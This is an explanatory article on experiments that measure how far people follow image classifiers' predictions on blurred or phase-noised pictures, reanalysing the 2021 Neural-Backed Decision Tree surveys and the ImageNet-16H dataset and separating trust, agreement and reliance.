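# Measuring whether people follow a model's predictions when images are hard to read

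## What these studies ask and why they make the image hard to read

Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions want to know what people do with a model's prediction. To find out, some degrade ordinary photographs until people can hardly tell what is in them, show a model's prediction next to each picture, and record each person's answer. They can then compare the answers with the correct ones, with the model's, and with the answers people give when they see no prediction.

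In the best-known study of this kind, *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) designed a survey to compare two ways of explaining a model's prediction. A trial goes roughly as follows. The participant sees a small photograph blurred into a few soft patches of colour, which could be a cat, a dog or the front of a truck, and has to name the object. The participant also sees different labels from two image-recognition models. One label comes with a copy of the picture that highlights the region that mattered most to the prediction. The other comes with a short chain of words, "Animal, Mammal, Cat". The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021 and introduced the Neural-Backed Decision Tree, a classifier that can list the steps to its answer.

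Other experiments show predictions from one model at a time. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) put a distorted photograph on the left of the screen, sixteen answer buttons (airplane, bear, bicycle and so on) in the middle, and the model's prediction on the right. The participant chose a class and submitted it with one of three buttons, for low, medium or high confidence.

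### What the model puts on the screen

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It first converts the pixels into a list of numbers, *x*, that summarises features of the picture. For every class *k* it also holds a list of the same length, *w*ₖ, which training has adjusted. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score *s*ₖ for that class. A formula named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

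*p*(*k*) = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Suppose there are only three classes, and a model gives a picture scores of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship. The probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the model's label is "cat".

A classifier always produces a probability for each class as well as a label, so the experimenter has to decide how much of this people see. Tejeda Lemus and Steyvers's group showed the probabilities for all sixteen classes. Each class had a cell on the screen, shaded from white to dark green according to its probability. A confident prediction appeared as one very dark cell, and an unsure one as several pale cells. These probabilities are the model's own estimates, and a model that assigns 90% to its answers is not necessarily right nine times in ten.

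Neither the label nor the probabilities give any reason for the prediction. Explanations are supposed to supply one, and two kinds matter here.

A saliency map is an overlay marking the pixels that most influenced the prediction. *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), an article for general readers, describes two of the several ways to compute one. Grad-CAM uses the network's gradients, which measure how much a small change in an internal value would change the output. RISE needs no access to the network's internal values. It hides random parts of the image, runs the model again each time, and counts a part as important if hiding it harms the prediction most.

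The resulting map shows which pixels influenced the prediction but not how the model used them. Wan and colleagues give the example of two photographs of water birds, which the model labelled as an eared grebe and a horned grebe. One of the labels was wrong, but the two maps looked almost the same, with the bird highlighted in both. Someone looking at the maps could confirm that each prediction depended on the bird but could not tell which label was wrong.

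A decision path lists the steps to a prediction. The Neural-Backed Decision Tree changes only the last stage of an ordinary network. It groups similar lists *w*ₖ, then groups those groups, until all the classes are in a single tree. Each branching point gets the average of the lists below it. The model then applies softmax across the branches that leave each branching point, and multiplies the probabilities along the path to a class to get the probability of that class. For one photograph of a cat, Wan and colleagues report a path of animal (99.47%), chordate (99.20%), carnivore (99.42%) and cat (99.86%). The probability of the whole path is about 98%.

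Unlike a map, a path gives a person intermediate claims to check one at a time. Someone who can make out four legs in a blurred picture can accept "animal" and still doubt "cat". But the branch names may not describe what actually separates the branches. The method builds the tree from the network's weights, then names each branching point with the narrowest noun that covers every class below it in WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns. The split itself may depend on something else, such as the background. When Wan and colleagues gave a tree pictures of seashores, a class it had never been trained on, 88% of them went down the branch for vehicles in blue surroundings, apparently because of the water. A participant who reads "Vehicle" on the screen can't tell that the background may have decided the branch.

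### Why the picture has to be hard

Most people can recognize a dog in a clear photograph. If a model predicts "dog" and the person also answers "dog", the match doesn't show whether the model influenced the person, because they would have given that answer anyway.

A little arithmetic shows how bad the problem is. Let *q* be the share of images on which a person would have given the model's answer without seeing it. Let *s* be the switch rate, the share of the remaining images on which the person changes to the model's answer after seeing it. If nobody abandons an answer that the model shares, then

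agreement = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

Say *q* is 0.98, as it might be when the pictures are clear and the model is good. A person who ignores the model completely agrees with it on 98% of images, and a person who obeys it completely agrees on 100%. The whole difference between ignoring the model and obeying it comes to two percentage points, and it rests on the few images where the person would have answered differently, about 12 in every 600. Now degrade the pictures until *q* falls to 0.30. Agreement can then lie anywhere between 30% and 100%, and a person who switches half the time ends up at 65%. (The figures are invented. The assumption that people keep an answer the model shares is one that Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, also make in their statistical model of advice-taking.)

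Tejeda Lemus and colleagues say they distorted their photographs to make a standard classification task more difficult. Wan and colleagues write that the blur "forces at least partial reliance" on the models, which lets them see which explanations lead people to agree.

Clear images are easier to recognise in some collections than in others. In the experiments of Tejeda and colleagues, which used sixteen everyday categories, people who saw undistorted images were close to perfect. CIFAR-10, the collection behind the blurred-image survey, has only ten classes, but its photographs measure just 32 by 32 pixels. Ho-Phuoc (2018) measured human accuracy on them in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* because earlier work had not done so properly. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports accuracy of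 about 82 to 83% for crowd workers who labelled the undegraded pictures. Those labels come from a benchmark built for studying labelling errors, so some of the mistakes may come from haste rather than from the pictures. Even so, experimenters have to measure accuracy on the clear images rather than assume people would get them right.

Clear images can still reveal influence when the model is wrong. If the model labels an obvious dog a truck and a participant answers "truck", that is strong evidence of influence. But agreement with a correct prediction on a clear image provides no evidence either way, and a good model's predictions are mostly correct.

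An image can also be too hard to read. People decide whether to believe a label partly by comparing it with the image. If the image is too blurred for that, following the model is their best available guess, so the experimenter would see a lot of influence but learn very little about judgement. A useful image is one that people often get wrong alone but can still partly read.

### Trust, agreement and reliance

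Writers on this subject often use three words as if they were interchangeable, and the experiments make little sense unless they are kept apart.

Trust is the belief or attitude that a model is dependable. A participant who ticks "I can depend on this model" on a questionnaire is reporting trust, whether or not she follows the model's prediction for the next image. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, takes this usage from the automation researchers Lee and See, who defined trust as an attitude and distinguished it from reliance, which is a behaviour.

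Agreement means only that the person's final answer matches the model's prediction. If a participant thinks a blurred shape is a ship, then sees that the model also predicted "ship" and answers "ship", she agrees with the model even though its prediction didn't change her answer.

A participant relies on a model only if its prediction causes her answer. For example, she would have said "dog" alone but answers "cat" because the model did. To establish reliance, a researcher needs some idea of what the participant would have answered alone, and can't get this from a screen that shows the prediction from the start. As Tejeda and colleagues point out, a person whose answer matches the prediction may have taken the advice or may have already reached the same answer.

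The three can differ in practice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how studies measure them, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. This seems especially likely with degraded images, where a participant may think poorly of the model but accept its label because the picture gives her no better basis for an answer. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) reports that questionnaires and behaviour did not match in several studies that collected both, and that researchers still most often measure trust by asking people to report it.

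In the blurred-image survey, Wan and colleagues describe their outcome as trust, but they measured agreement, which is how often people's answers matched each model's prediction.

### Following a model when it is beneficial

The question that Wan and colleagues set out to answer comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, who studied people estimating apartment prices with a model's help. Researchers had no agreed definition of an "interpretable" model, and this group argued that nobody could adjust or measure interpretability directly. A designer can change how many inputs a model uses, or whether its workings are visible, and can then observe what people manage to do. They proposed to observe the following:

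- how well people can estimate what the model will predict
- to what extent people follow its predictions when doing so is beneficial
- how well people can detect that the model has made a sizable mistake

Success at one of these doesn't imply success at another. A person might learn to guess a model's output accurately without knowing whether it is right. Experiments with degraded images mainly measure whether people follow the model's predictions.

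Class labels give a coarser measure of following than prices do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could measure how closely people followed a model by the distance between its predicted price and the person's final estimate. With labels, if the model predicts "cat", the person either answers "cat" or answers something else. A participant who keeps their original answer but goes from near-certainty to serious doubt because of the prediction therefore looks the same as one who ignored it.

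The word "beneficial" also has two readings. It can mean that the model is more accurate than the person overall, in which case the sensible policy is to follow it every time. It can also apply to each picture separately, so that following helps when the model is right and the person would have been wrong, and harms when the reverse is true. The second reading is much more demanding because people must detect the model's mistakes to follow it well. Someone who usually agrees with an accurate model meets the first standard but may not meet the second. The second reading also matches the current vocabulary. Raees and Papangelis use "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice, "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice, and "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

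The demanding reading is the one that matters wherever an organisation asks a person to check a model's output. Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, observe that people can improve their results by always following a model that is more accurate than they are. They then ask why a person should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons. The usual answer is that the person will catch some of what the model misses. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe this ability to complement the system as a central promise of keeping a human in the loop.

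European law now builds on that promise. Under *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers interpret outputs correctly, disregard or override them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the starting dates, which legislators postponed in July 2026, as 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

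For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If both reviewers see the same poor image and the same suggested match, and both rely on the suggestion in the strict sense, answering as they do because of it, the second confirmation adds almost no evidence to the first.

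## The 2021 blurred-image survey and what its numbers show

Wan and colleagues wanted an image classifier whose predictions people could check step by step, with little or no loss of accuracy. They ran three surveys to find out whether the steps help. In the blurred-image survey, people classified degraded pictures with two models' predictions on screen. In the error-spotting survey, they looked for the picture a model had misclassified, and in the expert-choice survey, they picked which of two models to trust. All the models were versions of ResNet-18, a common image network of moderate size, trained on CIFAR-10.

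### How the tree replaces the last layer

The Neural-Backed Decision Tree reuses the weights of the network's last layer. Because each branching point holds the average of the weight lists below it, the score of a branch is simply the average of the class scores below it:

*x* · (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)/*n* = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n*

The tree can therefore run on scores that the network already produces.

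In the earlier example, the scores were 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship. If the tree first separates animals from vehicles, the animal branch scores 2.5 and the vehicle branch 1, so softmax gives "animal" a probability of about 82%. Within the animal branch, cat gets 73% against dog. Both the tree and the ordinary network therefore answer "cat", with an overall probability of about 60% in the tree and 67% in the ordinary network.

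The ordinary network and the tree can also disagree. If the scores are 2.5 for cat, −1 for dog and 2 for ship, the ordinary network still answers "cat". But the low dog score brings the animal branch's average down to 0.75, so the tree answers "ship" with a probability of about 78%. The blurred-image survey uses disagreements like this one.

Averaging the weights of a finished network works badly when there are many classes, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100, it cut accuracy from 75.92% to 61.93%. Wan and colleagues therefore train the network further with an extra penalty, the tree supervision loss, which grows when the tree gives the correct class a low probability. This raised the tree's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 77.09%. On CIFAR-10 the tree reaches 94.82% and the ordinary network 94.97%, so the two are almost equally accurate on normal pictures.

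The wording of the explanations depends on the network too. A tree that Wan and colleagues built from a network with 93.64% accuracy put frog, cat and airplane in one group, while a tree from a network with 97.62% accuracy cleanly separated animals from vehicles.

### What people saw and how they answered

Participants first classified blurred pictures without help. Wan and colleagues had shrunk the photographs from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8. Participants gave 163 correct answers out of 600, an accuracy of 27.2%.

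Wan and colleagues describe this result as "not much more than guessing", but they don't state how many classes people could choose from. If people could choose from all ten, guessing would give about 60 correct answers, and they got nearly three times that. In that case, the images were very hard to read but not unreadable, and participants could still check a prediction against what they saw.

The next survey added two predictions beside the blurred picture, the ordinary network's label with its saliency map and the tree's label with its decision path. This is a concurrent design, meaning participants see the predictions while making a single decision. The two models predicted different classes for every example. Only the tree was right on 30% of examples, only the network was right on another 30%, and both were wrong on the remaining 40%.

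Assisted accuracy was 42.5%, or 255 correct answers out of 600, a gain of 15.3 percentage points. The answers divided as follows:

| Final answer | Answers | Share of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the tree's label | 312 | 52.0% |
| Same as the network's label | 167 | 27.8% |
| Neither label | 119 | 19.8% |

These add up to 598. Two answers are unaccounted for, which could shift some of the figures below by one or two.

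### The case that people trusted the tree more

Wan and colleagues conclude that the tree's explanations improved trust, and their argument is decent. People sided with the tree nearly twice as often as with the network. The two models were right equally often, so a difference in accuracy can't explain that preference. Most people couldn't name the blurred pictures with confidence, and apart from the labels, the explanation was the only visible difference between the two predictions.

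The expert-choice survey strengthens the argument because it used only pictures for which both models predicted the same class, so a difference in labels can't explain participants' preferences. Wan and colleagues asked participants whether they would trust the "expert" whose explanation was a saliency map, the one whose explanation was a decision path, or neither. Of the 374 who picked one of the two, 65.9% picked the decision path. The blurred-image survey set a quite different task but produced almost the same preference, with the tree accounting for 65.1% of the answers that matched either model.

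So people probably did like the decision paths better, but the expert-choice survey gives some reason to doubt that they were wise to. When the models' shared prediction was wrong, the preference for the tree rose to 73.5%. Neither expert deserved trust on those pictures, so the sensible answer was "neither". The count of 374 leaves out everyone who gave that answer, and Wan and colleagues don't report how many did.

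The 73.5% could also reflect good judgement by participants, because a decision path can show uncertainty that a single label hides. For one composite animal that could belong to two classes, the ordinary network assigned a 98% probability to "bird", while the tree was uncertain at one step and more than 96% confident at the others. If participants saw probabilities like these, some may have preferred the tree on wrong predictions because it looked less certain. Counting how many people chose "neither" on right and wrong predictions would help to separate the two explanations.

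### How many agreements were with wrong predictions

Wan and colleagues support their conclusion about trust by pointing out that 52% of answers agreed with the tree even though it was right on only 30% of examples. The same comparison can count against the tree. If the 600 answers were spread across the three kinds of example in the same proportions as the examples, the tree was right for 180 answers. People agreed with it 312 times, so they agreed with a wrong label at least 132 times.

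A similar calculation covers both models and doesn't need the assumption about spread. People agreed with one model or the other 479 times. Let *c* be the number of correct answers that matched neither model. The other correct answers, 255 − *c*, must all have matched a model that was right, so

wrong agreements = 479 − (255 − *c*) = 224 + *c*

Since 119 answers matched neither model, *c* lies between 0 and 119. Therefore, between 224 and 343 of the 479 agreements (47% to 72%) were with wrong predictions.

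The top of the range is unrealistic because it requires everyone who rejected both labels to have been correct. Unaided accuracy gives a more sensible ceiling. Both models were wrong for about 240 answers, and people working alone might have got 27.2% of these right, or about 65. If seeing two wrong labels didn't improve people's accuracy, and these pictures were no easier than the rest, the number of wrong agreements is between 224 and 289.

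Some participants who agreed with a wrong label would have made the same mistake unaided, so not all of these agreements are cases of over-reliance. Participants did not answer alone before seeing the labels, so nobody can tell how many of the wrong agreements the models caused.

Using agreement as the outcome also fits poorly with the definition of interpretability that Wan and colleagues adopt from Poursabzi-Sangdeh's group. Under that definition, a model is interpretable if a person can validate its prediction and determine when it has made a sizable mistake. Agreeing with a wrong label is a failure by that standard, but it still counts toward the tree's 52%.

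Hase and Shen, who reviewed some 70 papers on interpretability, worry that grading a model's explanations against ones people have written can reward an explanation for being convincing when it isn't truthful. Counting how often people agree with a model's predictions has the same weakness, because an explanation that sounded equally plausible for every prediction would score very well.

### Whether people chose well between the labels

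Participants scored 42.5%, better than the 30% they would have scored by always copying the tree, always copying the network, or tossing a coin between them. The most anyone could score by choosing between the two models' labels was 60%. Participants must have picked the right label more often than chance, found correct answers that neither model offered, or both.

Judging "beneficial" picture by picture means looking at the roughly 360 answers where exactly one model was right. People chose the right label in 255 − *c* of them, which is between 38% and 71%. With the more sensible ceiling of 65 for *c*, the range is 53% to 71%. People therefore did anywhere from barely to clearly better than a coin toss, and the totals don't narrow the range further.

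Even the upper end needs no help from the explanations. Two labels turn a question with ten options into something close to a question with two, which is easier for anyone who can see a little. A textbook model from the psychology of perception shows roughly how much easier. Suppose each class produces some evidence in the viewer's mind. The evidence for the right class is stronger by *d* on average, all of it varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the viewer picks the class with the strongest evidence. With *m* options, the chance of a correct answer is

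*P*(*m*) = ∫ φ(*x* − *d*) Φ(*x*)^(*m*−1) d*x*

where φ is the normal bell curve and Φ is the share of that curve lying below *x*. An accuracy of 27.2% with ten options corresponds to a *d* of about 0.77. The same viewer, choosing between only two options, would be right about 71% of the time.

One of the two labels is right on 60% of examples. If that viewer always picks the label that looks more like the blur, they score 0.71 × 60%, or about 42%, close to the 42.5% that participants scored.

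A match this close is partly luck. A fifth of the answers matched neither label, and a network's wrong label probably resembles the picture more than a random class would. The calculation also assumes that people had ten options in the unaided survey. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to attribute the 15-point gain to the explanations, because people who ignored the saliency maps and decision paths, and didn't particularly trust either model, could have gained about as much from a shortlist.

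The missing piece is a table of agreement by correctness: how often people agreed with each model when it was right, and how often when it was wrong. Without it, opposite accounts of the explanations fit the published totals. Here are two invented ones, counting the two missing answers as "neither":

| | Decision path helps people judge | Saliency map helps people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tree when it was right | 165 of 180 (92%) | 94 of 180 (52%) |
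| Agreed with the tree when it was wrong | 147 of 420 (35%) | 218 of 420 (52%) |
| Agreed with the network when it was right | 75 of 180 (42%) | 121 of 180 (67%) |
| Agreed with the network when it was wrong | 92 of 420 (22%) | 46 of 420 (11%) |
| Correct answers matching neither | 15 | 40 |
| All correct answers | 255 | 255 |

Both columns give 312 agreements with the tree and 167 with the network. In the left-hand column, people shown a decision path accept most of the tree's correct labels and reject most of its mistakes. In the right-hand column, they agree with the tree half the time whether or not it is right, and the saliency map, rather than the decision path, helps them tell correct labels from wrong ones. Anyone choosing an explanation method for a hospital or a border post would want to know which column is closer to the truth. Wan and colleagues scored every answer for correctness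 and agreement, so they must have had the data to fill in the table.

### What else could explain the preference

The blurred-image survey always showed the tree's label with a path and the network's label with a map, so nobody can separate the appeal of the explanation from the appeal of the label.

The two models were right equally often, but the tree's mistakes may have been more believable. Wan and colleagues found that the tree is better at broad categories. Given pictures of classes it had never seen, it correctly sorted 74.79% into animals or vehicles, against 66.08% for the ordinary network. If the same holds for the survey's pictures, the tree's mistakes would more often be like labeling a cat "dog", and the network's like labeling a cat "truck". Someone who can make out legs in the blur would then prefer the tree's wrong label even without reading the path. This is a guess, but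 the expert-choice result doesn't rule it out, because a preference for paths and a difference in labels could both have affected people's choices.

The comparison may also have been unfair to saliency maps. A map helps only if the viewer can tell what is in the region it marks. On an 8-by-8 blur, the map highlights some patches of colour among other patches of colour. The words "Animal, Mammal, Cat" stay perfectly readable however bad the picture gets. So the survey compared a text explanation with a visual one under conditions that disable the visual one, and the result says little about how people would use the two on a clear photograph. (If the map had been drawn over the sharp picture, it would have given the answer away. An accuracy of 42.5% suggests that it wasn't.)

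The survey is also odd because the models disagreed every time. A participant who sees two conflicting labels can infer that at least one model is wrong, a warning that people who work with a single model don't get. Choosing between two conflicting labels is a different task from deciding whether to follow one model. A participant who distrusts both models may still pick the less bad label, which the survey records as agreement.

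A survey could easily avoid some of these problems by showing everyone the same label, with a path for some people, a map for others and no explanation for the rest. Results from the label-only group would show how much of the gain came from the predictions alone. Hase and Shen say they are especially keen on studies of whether explanations help people and AI perform better together on tasks that are hard for either alone. The blurred-image survey has the right kind of task for that, but no label-only group.

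### What the paper leaves out

Wan and colleagues report the number of answers but not how many people took part or how many pictures they saw. A caption in their appendix mentions workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, where one person can often answer many questions.

These numbers determine how much weight the 600 answers can bear. If every answer were independent, the 15.3-point gain would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. But answers about the same picture tend to resemble each other, because some blurs are easier than others. A split of 30%, 30% and 40% could come from as few as ten pictures with 60 answers each. If the correlation between answers to the same picture were 0.1, those 600 answers would carry about as much information as

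600 / (1 + 59 × 0.1) ≈ 87

independent ones. The margin of error would grow to about 14 points, nearly as large as the gain. (The ten pictures and the correlation are invented for illustration.)

Wan and colleagues don't report whether both surveys used the same pictures. If the pictures differed, some of the gain in accuracy may come from an easier set. Picture difficulty would affect the comparison much less if the pictures were the same, since an easy picture would raise accuracy both with and without predictions.

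Wan and colleagues also don't report whether the models classified the sharp photographs or the blurred ones, which affects what the survey means. On sharp CIFAR-10 pictures, both models are wrong at most about 5% of the time. To reach 40%, Wan and colleagues would have had to hand-pick photographs that confuse networks even at full resolution, and people may find such photographs hard for reasons other than blur. The models would have had much sharper images than the participants, which is normally an excellent reason to follow a model, but the selection would have cancelled that advantage by leaving each model right only 30% of the time.

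If the models saw the blurred versions, a mix with many errors is less surprising. The models would have had no better view than the participants and would have been about as accurate, at 30% against 27.2%. Following either model on every picture would have raised participants' average accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Wan and colleagues do not mention, in either case, telling participants how accurate the models were. People who assume a computer is usually right will reasonably rely on it when they can hardly see the picture. Participants who knew each label had a 30% chance of being correct might have behaved quite differently.

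### Spotting the model's mistakes

The error-spotting survey comes closest to testing the definition of interpretability that Wan and colleagues adopted. Each participant saw three pictures, two that the model had classified correctly and one that it had misclassified, and had to pick out the misclassified one without seeing the model's final prediction. Some answers came from people who saw saliency maps and class probabilities, and others from people who saw the tree's path with a probability at each step and the last step removed, such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)". Of the 600 answers collected for each kind of explanation, 237 were correct with the tree and 87 with saliency maps.

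Wan and colleagues describe the tree's result as nearly three times better than the saliency map's. But someone who picks one picture in three at random will be right about 200 times in 600, or 33.3%, so the tree's 39.5% is a modest improvement on guessing. With saliency maps, people gave 87 correct answers, far too few to be bad luck. Wan and colleagues say the task is nearly impossible with a map, since a map usually highlights the main object whether the prediction is right or wrong, but that would explain a score near 200, not 87. Either something in the display steered people away from the mistake, or the format allowed answers such as "none of these", in which case 200 is the wrong benchmark. The survey's description doesn't make clear which, and until that is known, we can't conclude much from the threefold ratio.

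The tree also revealed most of the hidden label, such as "Animal, Mammal", whereas the map revealed none of it. Anyone who saw those words next to a photograph of a truck could tell that the model was wrong. Part of the tree's advantage may therefore come from revealing the model's prediction, which an ordinary display already does by printing the label.

The overall score understates the tree's usefulness, because about 37% of its errors happen at the last step, for example between cat and dog, which participants couldn't see. Those errors account for roughly 222 of the 600 answers, and people would get about 74 of them right by guessing. That leaves about 163 correct answers out of the other 378, or 43%, so people missed the mistake more often than they found it even when it was visible in the path.

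## Choosing how to degrade the image and how far

To make people need a model's help, an experimenter has to decide what to remove from the image and how much. This choice usually affects the model's predictions too, so it determines how often the model can help or mislead people.

### Downsampling, blur and phase noise

A photograph is mathematically a sum of striped patterns, some with a few broad stripes and others with hundreds of thin ones. The broad stripes carry the layout of light and dark areas, and the thin ones carry edges and texture. Each pattern has an amplitude, the strength of its contrast, and a phase, the position of its bright stripes.

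Downsampling replaces each block of pixels with a single pixel, usually the block's average. The 2021 survey reduced images from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8, which left 64 pixels out of 1,024. A row of eight pixels can show at most four separate bright stripes, so all finer detail is permanently lost. How recognisable the image is also depends on how software enlarges it for the screen. Displaying each pixel as a hard-edged square adds edges that were never in the scene, which can make the object harder to recognise than a smooth enlargement would.

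Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ pixels, which the experimenter can raise as gradually as they like. In a picture *N* pixels wide, a pattern with *n* stripes keeps this share of its amplitude:

exp(−2π²σ²*n*²/*N*²)

Blurring a 224-pixel-wide image with a σ of 10 pixels leaves a pattern of 4 stripes with 53% of its contrast, a pattern of 8 stripes with 8%, and a pattern of 16 stripes with almost none. A person may not notice a pattern at 8% of its original contrast, but a network can learn to use it. Blur may therefore take more information away from people than from a network trained on blurred images, even when both get the same file.

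Phase noise leaves the amplitudes alone and moves the stripes. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, produced it in three steps:

1. A Fourier transform converts the picture into an amplitude and a phase for every frequency, that is, for every striped pattern.
2. For each frequency, the program draws a random angle between −*w* and *w*, with all angles equally likely, and adds it to the phase. Frequencies come in mirrored pairs, and both members of a pair get matching shifts so that the result is still an ordinary picture.
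3. An inverse transform turns the old amplitudes and the new phases back into pixels.

With *w* = 0 nothing changes. With *w* = 180 degrees every phase is completely random, and only the mix of coarse and fine texture survives. In between, the correlation between the original pixels and the distorted ones is on average

sin(*w*)/*w*

with *w* in radians. It falls from 0.71 at 80 degrees to 0.38 at 125.

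An edge appears where the bright stripes of many patterns line up. Phase noise shifts these patterns, which breaks up outlines until the object looks like cloudy texture. It shifts broad patterns as well as thin ones, so it damages both layout and detail, whereas blur mostly spares the layout. Someone looking at a blurred animal can often rule out "ship" without being able to tell a cat from a dog. Phase noise probably makes such partial recognition less common. This matters if the study tests decision paths, because a participant can check "Animal" only if the picture still shows roughly what kind of thing it contains.

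### The ImageNet-16H dataset

Many studies of noisy images use images from ImageNet-16H, which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) describe in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They took 1,200 photographs, 75 from each of 16 everyday classes such as chair, oven, truck and bear, and applied phase noise to each at *w* = 80, 95, 110 and 125 degrees, which made 4,800 pictures. At least six people classified each picture and rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

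*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) reports 32,431 human answers, while Steyvers and colleagues report 28,997, from 145 people who each classified 200 pictures. The smaller number fits the counts in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which reports 7,247 answers at the lowest noise level and 7,239 at the highest. The larger number may come from a fuller version of the data.

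The dataset also includes predictions from five image networks, with a probability for each of the 16 classes. Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned each network on noisy pictures and kept four versions, ranging from no extra training to ten passes through the pictures. Some of the resulting 20 models are less accurate than people, and others are more accurate.

Researchers reuse ImageNet-16H because it already has difficulty levels, human answers and a choice of models, so they can test a method on a computer without recruiting anyone. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) merged one person's label with a network's probabilities. The people were wrong on 9.99% of pictures and the network on 11.1%, but the merged answers were wrong on 6.62%. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple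 Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) used the dataset's human answers to simulate teams of experts.

The people in ImageNet-16H never saw a model's prediction. The dataset can show how accurate people are unaided and which pictures a model could help them with, but not whether they would follow its advice. Readers of later papers may therefore want to check whether the "experts" who improved with a model's help were real people. For example, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) simulated its expert from a table of how often real participants mistook each class for another.

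### Finding a useful level

The same simulation gives unaided accuracy at each noise level. The table below compares it with the accuracy of VGG-19, one of the five networks, after ten passes of fine-tuning. The last two columns estimate the number of pictures in a session of 200 on which the model could correct or mislead someone.

| Noise level *w* | Correlation with original | People alone | VGG-19 | Person wrong, model right | Person right, model wrong |
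|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 0.71 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 18 | 18 |
| 95° | 0.60 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 25 | 18 |
| 110° | 0.49 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 39 | 22 |
| 125° | 0.38 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 63 | 25 |

(The estimates assume that the person and the model make mistakes independently. Pictures that are hard for one are often hard for the other, so the true numbers are probably lower.)

Much less distortion than this leaves very little to measure, since people are close to perfect on the undistorted pictures. With extreme distortion, their accuracy falls to chance (1 in 16, or 6.25%) and they have no grounds for rejecting any label.

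The levels in between suit different questions. At 125 degrees, the model could correct a person's wrong answer on up to 63 pictures, which is enough to measure whether people follow it. But the model is also 19 points more accurate than people at that level, so they could do well by always copying it. To test whether people can tell good predictions from bad ones, it is better to use a level where the two accuracies are close, such as 80 or 95 degrees for this network. Fewer pictures are informative at those levels, so the study needs more participants or longer sessions.

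Steyvers and colleagues found a similar limit when they combined human and machine answers statistically. Across 320 comparisons, a person paired with a network outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of networks only if the person and the network had similar accuracy. Their formula weighs the two answers more consistently than a participant is likely to, so the range in which pairing helps may be narrower for real people.

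Nobody can reliably predict accuracy at each level of degradation for a new set of pictures, so experimenters run a pilot. In preliminary tests for *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), Dodge and Karam found that people were still highly accurate when the added noise had a standard deviation of 100, and they extended the noise range well beyond that.

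A good pilot measures how accurately people and the model classify the same image files at each of several levels of degradation, without showing people the model's predictions. Each participant should see a photograph only once, as in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, because anyone who has seen the clear version will recognise the distorted one. Accuracy should also be checked for each picture, since an average of 60% could mean that most pictures are moderately hard, or that 60% are obvious and the rest are impossible, which would leave almost no pictures that test anyone's judgement.

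### How the model copes with the same pictures

A 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three networks trained on ordinary photographs, using twelve kinds of distortion and 82,880 trials. People were more accurate on nearly all the distortions, by a small margin for phase noise and a larger one for blur. As the pictures got worse, the networks also gave a few answers more and more often. ResNet-152, for example, labelled most pictures with phase noise as dogs or birds. In a reliance study, a participant who keeps seeing "bird" may stop believing the model without judging the individual pictures.

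The same researchers then trained networks directly on distorted pictures. These networks beat people by a large margin on the distortion they had trained on, but the skill transferred poorly to other distortions. A network trained on every distortion except one kind of pixel noise scored only 11 to 14% on that kind, while a network trained on it scored above 70%. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* similarly reports that training on blur did not close the gap with people on other kinds of filtered pictures. Calling a model "robust" therefore means little without naming the distortion.

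Fine-tuning lets an experimenter choose whether the model or the person is more accurate. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* compared people with networks that had made one pass through the noisy pictures. People were more accurate than the networks at 80 degrees of noise, but most of the networks were more accurate than people at 125. After ten passes, VGG-19 was as accurate as people at 80 degrees. Unless a paper states how much fine-tuning the model had and how accurate it was at each noise level, readers can't tell whether it was sensible for participants to follow it.

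If participants see the model's probabilities, the experimenter has to check those as well. Kerrigan and colleagues note that modern networks tend to be overconfident. They also show that two equally accurate models can differ in how much they add to a person's answer if one model's probabilities better match how often it is right.

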